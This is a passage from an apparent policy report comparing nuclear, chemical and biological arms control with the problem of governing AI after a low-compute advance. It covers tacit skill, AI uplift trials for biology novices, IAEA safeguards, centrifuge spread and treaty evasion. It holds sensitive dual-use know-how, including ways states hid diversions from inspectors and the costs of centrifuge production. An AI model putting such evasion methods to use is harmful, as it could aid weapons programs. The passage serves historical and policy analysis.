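In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this distinction to challenge the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. Their article became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They accepted that nuclear physics textbooks would survive disarmament. But if building a bomb also takes tacit skill, that skill would fade when the work stopped and disappear when the last practitioners died. After perhaps two generations, even a government with the old drawings would have to repeat much of the original invention.

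The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected an easy job once they had the uranium and plutonium. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining. The first plan, in 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Some of them were purifying plutonium, which the planners had not foreseen, but many were solving engineering problems that the physicists had assumed would be easy.

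MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers by then had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They were pleased when a prediction came within 25% of a bomb's measured yield. They relied on judgment to decide which results to trust, and newcomers took five to ten years to acquire it. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. Many of those interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress the value of experience. But neither colleagues who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgment.

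Later bomb programs give more mixed support. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took five years and ended up with a different design. Livermore, a second American laboratory founded in 1952, had access to the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos, but its first two test devices failed. Its staff had tried something new, so the failures are weak evidence of how hard copying is.

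The durations are hard to interpret, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, because the foreign programs also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Their first tests also seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill has to come from a teacher. The hydrogen bomb spread faster. The United States took seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France, at eight years, took longer. A country that follows another already knows the weapon can be built, which saves it a lot of doubt and wasted effort.

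Buying equipment can replace some skill, but Iraq's experience suggests that it doesn't replace all of it. From the mid-1970s Iraq acquired specialized furnaces, presses, cameras and weapons-relevant software from Western companies, but in 1991 it still had no settled bomb design. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, and a shortage of skilled people explains much of the rest.

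MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude only that losing skills slows rearmament, perhaps for long enough that other countries notice. They do not rule out a short cut to a crude bomb, and they note that a civilian nuclear industry would keep some of the relevant skills alive. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, they point out that even South Africa's small secret program was well known to American intelligence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of skill as a supporting factor, alongside the dismantling of the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons.

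### The Nth Country Experiment

Three decades earlier, Livermore had tested how far a small team could get in designing a nuclear weapon without secret information. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one for an imaginary "Nth country". A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, has assembled the surviving documents.

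They could read only open literature but could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The weapon had to have a militarily significant yield. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have given them a hint.

The team thought a uranium bomb would be much quicker to design but chose a plutonium one, partly because the harder problem appealed to them. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. Livermore's experts then told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device.

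But nobody built it, so the team did not have to produce plutonium, which by the project's estimate required a $60 million complex of reactor and processing plants, several hundred staff and about $10 million a year. They also did not have to shape the metal or cast the explosives, the kind of work that had delayed the Soviet and British teams. All three members were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

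They also didn't learn whether the design would work until veteran designers told them. A real Nth country would have had to trust its own calculations or test the design. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that secrecy about bomb design offers little protection against good physicists with access to a library, but it hardly bears on MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about manufacturing.

### Where weapons programs found their experts

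Governments seeking nuclear weapons mostly acquired this know-how by training their own people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for projects to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed, fearing that they would sell their expertise abroad, but the exodus to rogue states never came. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) found that successful nuclear programs almost never gave significant work to foreign recruits. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear energy, and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board.

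By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. A program that watched only for Russian experts leaving the country would have missed the Iranians trained there.

Iran learned other things by trial and error. Many of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves before engineers realized that sweat from the assemblers' bare hands was unbalancing them. Carrigan thinks Iran probably lost only weeks of work and some machines before making the discovery. Working from someone else's plans can take longer than working without them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop a centrifuge from stolen plans, against an average of two years for countries that designed a simpler type themselves.

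### Aum Shinrikyo

A private group has fewer ways to train people than a government. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with science graduates among its members, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no confirmed victims. The anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. The group did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than twenty people with it in 1994 and 1995.

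In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes Aum's biological failures largely to how it organized the work. Living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals, so people need long practice with them and have to tell one another what went wrong. Aum gave the job to a few loyal members with little relevant experience and kept it secret from most of the rest. The secrecy hid the project from the police, but also from people who might have corrected its mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar trouble in state programs, including the enormous Soviet one, whose institutes struggled to pass know-how to one another.

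This explanation is good but probably incomplete. Choosing a harmless strain is as much a factual error as a lack of practiced skill. A well-informed adviser could have pointed out the error, and a similar group today could ask an AI model.

### Trials of AI help for novices

By early 2025, AI models were doing better than specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether this skill would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, because earlier hands-on studies had been brief or involved no more than ten people.

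*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, which together modeled the steps of producing a virus.

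Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also generally got further through the procedures. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

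That interval includes both no benefit and a fairly large one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to find.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and the AI group found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

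The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that included an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

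*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and laboratory work. It also raises the possibility that people with basic university training gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues' trial can't settle that, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It also tested models from mid-2025, so its results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do for a beginner.

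Better equipment can lower the barrier too. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In its early days each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

### How much of machine learning is tacit

Almost all the work of developing an AI model happens on a computer, where the trials found that AI helps most. The training code also spells out each step in a form a machine can run. Someone who copies the code, data and settings therefore has the procedure itself, with no unwritten detail like the fabric gloves to rediscover.

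People in the industry often say that only a small group, perhaps fewer than a thousand worldwide, could be trusted to build a frontier model. That figure is an impression rather than a count, but companies pay as if something like it were true. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta already had plenty of chips and could read the same papers as everyone else, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed that April.

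Much of what these people know is about working at large scale. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its reproduction of GPT-3, the engineers published their logbook. Over about two months they had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times because hardware failed or training became unstable. Each time, they had to judge whether to return to an earlier checkpoint and what to change. Engineers also have to guess which ideas that worked in a small model will work in a large one, because a company can't afford many full-size runs to find out. Nuclear weapons designers had much the same problem, since they could run only a limited number of tests.

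High pay doesn't show that the knowledge is tacit, though. An engineer who changes employers may also bring unpublished methods, which a leaked document could carry just as well. And a company about to spend billions of dollars on chips has reason to pay a great deal for someone who makes slightly better decisions than the next candidate.

A low-compute advance would remove much of the need for skill in running large computing systems. Sixteen chips fit in two machines, and a competent engineer can keep them running. Small experiments take hours, so a team can learn from its mistakes much faster than Iran did with its centrifuges. Judgment would still matter for the final run, because it might occupy the whole cluster for a year, and a group that got it wrong would lose that time.

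### How quickly followers catch up

Leading AI companies have usually kept their advantage for months, rather than the years we would expect if tacit knowledge were a strong barrier. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year later Anthropic and Google had models of similar ability. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and published both the weights and a description of the method. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb, even with a description of the American one.

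DeepSeek also fits the pattern that Carrigan found in nuclear programs, because it staffed its research largely with young graduates of Chinese universities. But it had thousands of chips, and the paper on its V3 model lists roughly two hundred contributors. OpenAI has accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have saved some work. Its success shows how fast know-how moves between well-equipped organizations, but is weaker evidence of how fast it would reach a few people in a rented office.

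A closer match for the small group came within weeks of R1. Niklas Muennighoff and others, mostly at Stanford, turned an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba into a reasoning model with just 1,000 training examples. The worked reasoning in those examples came from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, and the result beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. The researchers had copied the last and cheapest stage of the process, which is weak evidence of whether they could have managed the rest.

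The skill barrier probably adds months to a small group's wait before it can do a full training run, or perhaps a year or two if its members are inexperienced. But if the compute requirement falls by a factor of six each year, they would have about three and a half years to practice on smaller models while they waited for it to fall far enough, and their inexperience might not delay them at all.

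## Controlling materials and facilities: nuclear and chemical weapons

The physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment designed a working bomb from library books, but it could not have exploded without several kilograms of plutonium. Nuclear controls depend on restricting access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call producing this material the most difficult step in building a weapon.

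Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions and is only about 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to exploit that small difference in weight over and over. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a government has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, the sites that produced the two materials took more than four-fifths of the budget, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4%.

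### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise to forgo nuclear weapons and to let the agency check all their peaceful nuclear material.

A government first declares its nuclear material, starting from the point where uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the government must also give the agency preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The agency uses the design to work out how someone could remove material and where to take measurements. Inspectors later check that the plant matches the design.

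The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. About once a year the staff measure everything on hand and calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left, so if the staff find 108 kg, 2 kg is missing. Someone may have stolen it, or the measurements may be slightly off. At plants that separate plutonium, the measurements are typically uncertain by about 1%. A large commercial plant may handle 8,000 kg a year, and 1% of that is 80 kg. By the agency's reckoning that is enough for ten bombs, so accounting alone can't protect a plant of that size.

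Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact and the video has no gaps, an inspector doesn't need to open the container and measure its contents again. On each visit, inspectors compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, and measure a sample of the material. The glossary lists the tricks they look for, including dummy fuel, falsified records, and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. A government might also remove a little material at a time, so that each loss is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

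The agency plans its inspections around two figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The conversion time is how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, if it had already built and tested everything else. Traditionally, the agency has aimed to detect a diversion within the periods in the last column.

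| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
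| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The one-month detection goal is longer than the time needed to convert metal into bomb parts, so a well-prepared government could finish the parts before inspectors returned.

Critics also think the quantities are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and Moore describes the IAEA as chronically short of money. Member states therefore have a financial reason to keep the current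 figures, even if weapon designers can now use less material.

### How enrichment plants shrank

The Manhattan Project considered enriching uranium in centrifuges, but its director, General Leslie Groves, dropped the idea because the machines kept breaking down, as the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts. The project turned to gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and it needs far less power than diffusion. By 1960, engineers in several countries knew how to make a centrifuge that lasted.

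*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes a comparison of the two kinds of plant by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. Atomic Archive's *Manhattan Project Signature Facilities* gives the construction cost of K-25, the Oak Ridge diffusion plant.

| | K-25 at Oak Ridge, 1945 | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 12,000 at its peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
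| Area | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times the consumption of Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Cost | $500 million, or about $6.5 billion in 2014 prices | As little as $20 million in 2014 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because K-25 was the first plant of its kind and had a larger planned output. Even so, when the cost falls by a factor of about 300, more actors can afford to try.

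Kemp reviews the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski. Seventeen of the twenty began with small, simple machines that export controls hardly affect. Fourteen developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. Programs working alone took about 25 months on average, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production. The American and British teams of 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff, used ordinary metalworking equipment and finished in about 15 months. Australia's program, the slowest on record, never had more than six people and took almost six years.

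Most of these programs relied on reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner after the war. The US government hired him to reproduce it, released his reports to the public, and only then tried to classify the subject worldwide.

A plant that makes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year needs about 5,000 simple Soviet-type centrifuges. Unskilled workers made parts for the first British pilot plant on an assembly line. A workforce of 15 to 30 could produce all 5,000 centrifuges in a year by making 20 a day. In 1959 the German firm Degussa offered a comparable machine for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 prices. At that price, 5,000 would cost less than $10 million. Suppliers need a license to export finished rotor tubes and the special power supplies that drive them. But a government can shape its own tubes from uncontrolled metal, and the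 British drove their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

Such plants are also hard to find. The Soviet Union opened its first in 1957, but American intelligence continued to conclude that it had none until Russia disclosed them about 34 years later. Libya's program went undetected for about 16 years. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges and that policy should concentrate on why governments want nuclear weapons. Quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he says the change came about because countries' own abilities have grown while the technology for making a bomb has stayed the same.

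Kemp's figures for time and staff cover only the development of a machine. A government that wants a weapon must also build the plant, supply it with uranium gas and make a bomb. Several countries in the sample, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan, were also established industrial economies. Kemp replies that a program today would have better machine tools, desktop computers and far more published research. That makes his conclusion plausible for many poorer countries, but few of them have tested it.

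### Do supply controls still buy time?

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Nine states have them now. If technology were the main obstacle, the centrifuge should have led to many more nuclear powers. Supporters of controls can count the small number as a success, but it also fits Kemp's view that most governments able to build a bomb chose not to.

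The more useful dispute is over whether countries that wanted centrifuges needed foreign help to build them. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and had to buy from abroad. Kemp answers that Pakistan and Iran had programs before they received help and would almost certainly have succeeded alone. Nobody can check what would have happened without that help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, takes a middle view in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, accepting that controls are a temporary hurdle but noting that they force a government to develop the technology itself and spend time correcting its mistakes.

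Kemp concedes part of this in MIT News' *3 Questions*. He says that a government must still know how to run a research program, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Controls that would hardly inconvenience Sweden could therefore still delay Libya by ten years. This matters because isolated, badly run governments are often the ones that other countries most want to stop.

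### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco. He left in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, built up Pakistan's enrichment program, and later sold the technology abroad.

Jack Boureston's history of the centrifuge in *Nuclear Engineering International* (2004) describes what the network's customers received. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and most of the parts for 200 more, then ordered 10,000 of a better model. It also received assembly and test instructions, and people attended training on several continents. North Korea reportedly bought designs, a few finished machines and a list of the equipment needed to make thousands. The network also sold Libya drawings for a nuclear warhead. Investigators later found other warhead designs in digital form on computers belonging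 to Swiss members of the network, and they could not establish how many copies existed. The Swiss government destroyed the files it had, but this did not affect any copies held elsewhere.

The parts were easier to deal with. Much of Libya's equipment was still packed when the country gave up its program in December 2003, and the United States flew the machines out within a few months.

Kemp and Montgomery agree that Khan's plans were incomplete and described a machine too difficult for his customers, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kemp takes the episode to suggest that governments do better when they work alone. Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation, because governments drawn in by the offer of a shortcut ended up with slow programs that others could watch. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they tracked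 a shipment of centrifuge parts from the factory until officials seized it from the ship *BBC China* in 2003. Knowledge of the design also helped whoever sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

Montgomery's account is persuasive about Libya but less so about North Korea, which chose the better of Khan's designs and soon began making the parts at home. The next case may also be harder to detect. Investigators found Khan's customers largely through their purchases, and as Kemp points out, a government that has learned from their experience will buy less and keep quiet. Montgomery doubts that even a self-sufficient plant can stay hidden, because centrifuges give off heat, which probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret site at Kangson.

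### Iraq's obsolete method

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which it could pursue secretly within its own borders. Its largest effort used electromagnetic separation, in which machines called calutrons give uranium atoms an electric charge and fire them through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a different collector. Oak Ridge had used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but shut most of them down after the war because they used so much power and labor to produce so little. The United States published much of the design, and Western experts assumed that nobody would choose such an inefficient process again.

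The waste mattered less to Iraq than the availability of the design. Its engineers could work from open literature and make or order many of the parts without alerting export control officials. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year and confirmed that all the fuel Iraq had declared was there, while Iraqi scientists worked on the secret program in other buildings at the same site.

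The calutrons became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks hauling away the huge magnet parts. Iraq also had a centrifuge program and planned to run 500 machines by 1996. At least two experts from a German Urenco contractor had supplied the program with blueprints and advice. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel between inspections, but the war interrupted that plan.

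A regime built around a choke point can therefore fail if someone is willing to use a worse method. Iraq got around the controls this way, accepting drawbacks that experts had assumed it would not. Someone evading a limit on AI chips might likewise accept slow or inefficient training that no company would consider.

### The Additional Protocol and its limits

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked whether a government's declaration was correct. Iraq's declaration was correct about what it covered but left out most of the program. In 1993 the IAEA began working out how to check that a declaration was also complete, and in 1997 its governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that governments can choose to sign.

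A government that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency about uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialized equipment, and enrichment research, even if it involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. Laboratories can identify enriched uranium in a single microscopic particle, so dust from a cleaned-out workshop may still show that enriched uranium was there. By about 2021, 136 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

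Even under the protocol, inspectors need a reason to ask about an undeclared building, such as a satellite photograph, an odd purchase or a tip from an intelligence service. A small centrifuge workshop that has never handled uranium leaves no enriched dust for them to find. Governments can also refuse to sign, as Syria did for many years, or stop complying, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021. The governments that wrote the protocol agreed to declare their laboratories' development projects, but they left theoretical and basic scientific research out of what must be reported.

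Military force doesn't remove ideas either. Kemp contrasts the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor with Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria had depended on North Korea for its reactor and could not rebuild it, whereas the bombing of Osirak seems to have strengthened Iraq's determination to develop its own methods.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, hold or use chemical weapons, whose ingredients are much easier to find than plutonium. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply.

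The ban covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless someone has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. A new poison is thus illegal as a weapon from the day a chemist invents it. But an inspector can't see a purpose, so the convention also sorts known chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some close ingredients, with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection.
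- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with modest commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and is one step away from mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics.

Companies report production above set amounts, and in a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, including many that make no scheduled chemicals but have equipment that could. Most are therefore likely to go years without a visit. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

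The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best on objects that inspectors could count. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW staff monitored their destruction until the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. That is a major achievement, although it covers only what governments chose to declare.

Novichok nerve agents exposed a weakness in the schedules. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret, and one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the program in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Governments left the agents off the schedules, apparently in part because they feared that listing them would draw attention to the recipes. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok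 on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019. The following year, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar compound that was still unlisted.

Using any of these substances as a weapon was illegal throughout, because the ban was based on purpose. The lists only affected what companies and governments had to report. A list of prohibited AI training methods would have the same weakness, since a developer could alter a method slightly to get around the list, and publishing it would show people which methods were worth trying.

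Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. Impurities in the 2017 sarin linked it to Syria's original stockpile, which Syria had evidently not declared in full. The schedules don't list chlorine, because millions of tonnes of it are used worldwide to treat water and make plastics. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to the program, far more than Assad had declared.

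Kemp cites chemical weapons as a model for controlling nuclear weapons through shame instead of technology. In the MIT interview, he says that the few dictators who built chemical weapons became outcasts and eventually lost power. He leaves out the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stockpiles. Assad also stayed in office for eleven years after the chemical attack near Damascus. A norm against chemical weapons does exist, since nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and even Syria denied using the weapons, but it did not protect the people Assad's forces attacked.

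### What this means for a low-compute advance

Nuclear safeguards have survived the spread of bomb physics, and so far of centrifuge designs, because making a bomb still requires scarce equipment and material. Even a small centrifuge plant needs thousands of machines and several tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb. A government that has the knowledge still has to obtain them, and each step gives other countries a chance to notice. Chips can serve the same function for AI as long as a dangerous model requires a great many of them.

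Governments had decades to adjust to the centrifuge. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, in a little over three years it will fall by the same factor as the cost of an enrichment plant did between K-25 and Kemp's $20 million example. The IAEA took six years to go from discovering Iraq's calutrons to completing the text of the Additional Protocol. In six years, at the same rate of decline, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of more than 46,000.

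After a low-compute advance, the necessary chips would be more like chlorine than plutonium. They would be so common in ordinary business that owning them would not be evidence of a dangerous purpose. Governments could still ban dangerous purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and punish people they caught. That would deter governments and companies with something to lose, but inspectors would no longer have a scarce material to count.

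## Biological weapons and hazardous biology research

Governments have already had to write rules for biological weapons, which require no scarce material that inspectors could track. Many of the organisms that could be used occur in nature, breweries and vaccine factories use much of the same equipment, and much of the science is in textbooks. Making and using these weapons still takes skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed. But of all existing weapons, they are the most similar to a dangerous AI model after an advance that lets people build one with little compute.

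### A ban based on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members. They promise not to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins unless the type and quantity fit a peaceful or protective purpose. The convention also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention could hardly have banned disease-causing organisms outright, because hospitals need samples of them for diagnosis and companies have to grow them to make vaccines. A test based on purpose also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But the test is hard to apply to defensive research. Scientists who want to know whether a vaccine will protect soldiers may have to produce the agent they expect an enemy to use, and the same experiment could help someone plan an attack.

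The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, which President Nixon's advisers thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. Western governments decided a ban was worth having even if they couldn't check whether others complied. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the other permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but many don't send them.

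The accounting used to safeguard plutonium would not work for biological agents, because organisms multiply. A laboratory can regrow a culture from a trace, so a balanced inventory proves very little. Equipment is an equally poor guide to what a laboratory is making. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and may be in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

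### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons program. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, to work secretly alongside the military laboratories. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. They worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus, and the program continued for about twenty years after the signing.

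Outsiders got their first strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but some respected American scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and outside investigators could not visit the site. A team of American and Russian researchers settled the question only in the 1990s, by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

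Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed far more when he defected to Britain during a business trip to France in 1989. The British and American governments raised his account privately with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered it to end. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States later that year and described an effort much larger than Western analysts had assumed. A 1992 agreement on further visits broke down within a few years, and Russia's military laboratories never let foreign inspectors in.

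Satellite photographs of many of these buildings did not reveal what people did inside them, but insiders could explain it. Even so, tens of thousands of people kept the secret for fifteen years before a senior one defected, and some of what Alibek said remains disputed. A group working with sixteen chips might have only five or six members, which would leave far fewer people who could report it.

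Alibek also recalled his superiors telling staff that the United States was secretly cheating too. The treaty had no inspectors, so honest members could not disprove such claims.

### Why the verification protocol failed

In the early 1990s, the Soviet revelations and fears about Iraq persuaded members to reconsider verification, and in 1995 they began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and allow a faster investigation when another member made an accusation. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, and the negotiations stopped.

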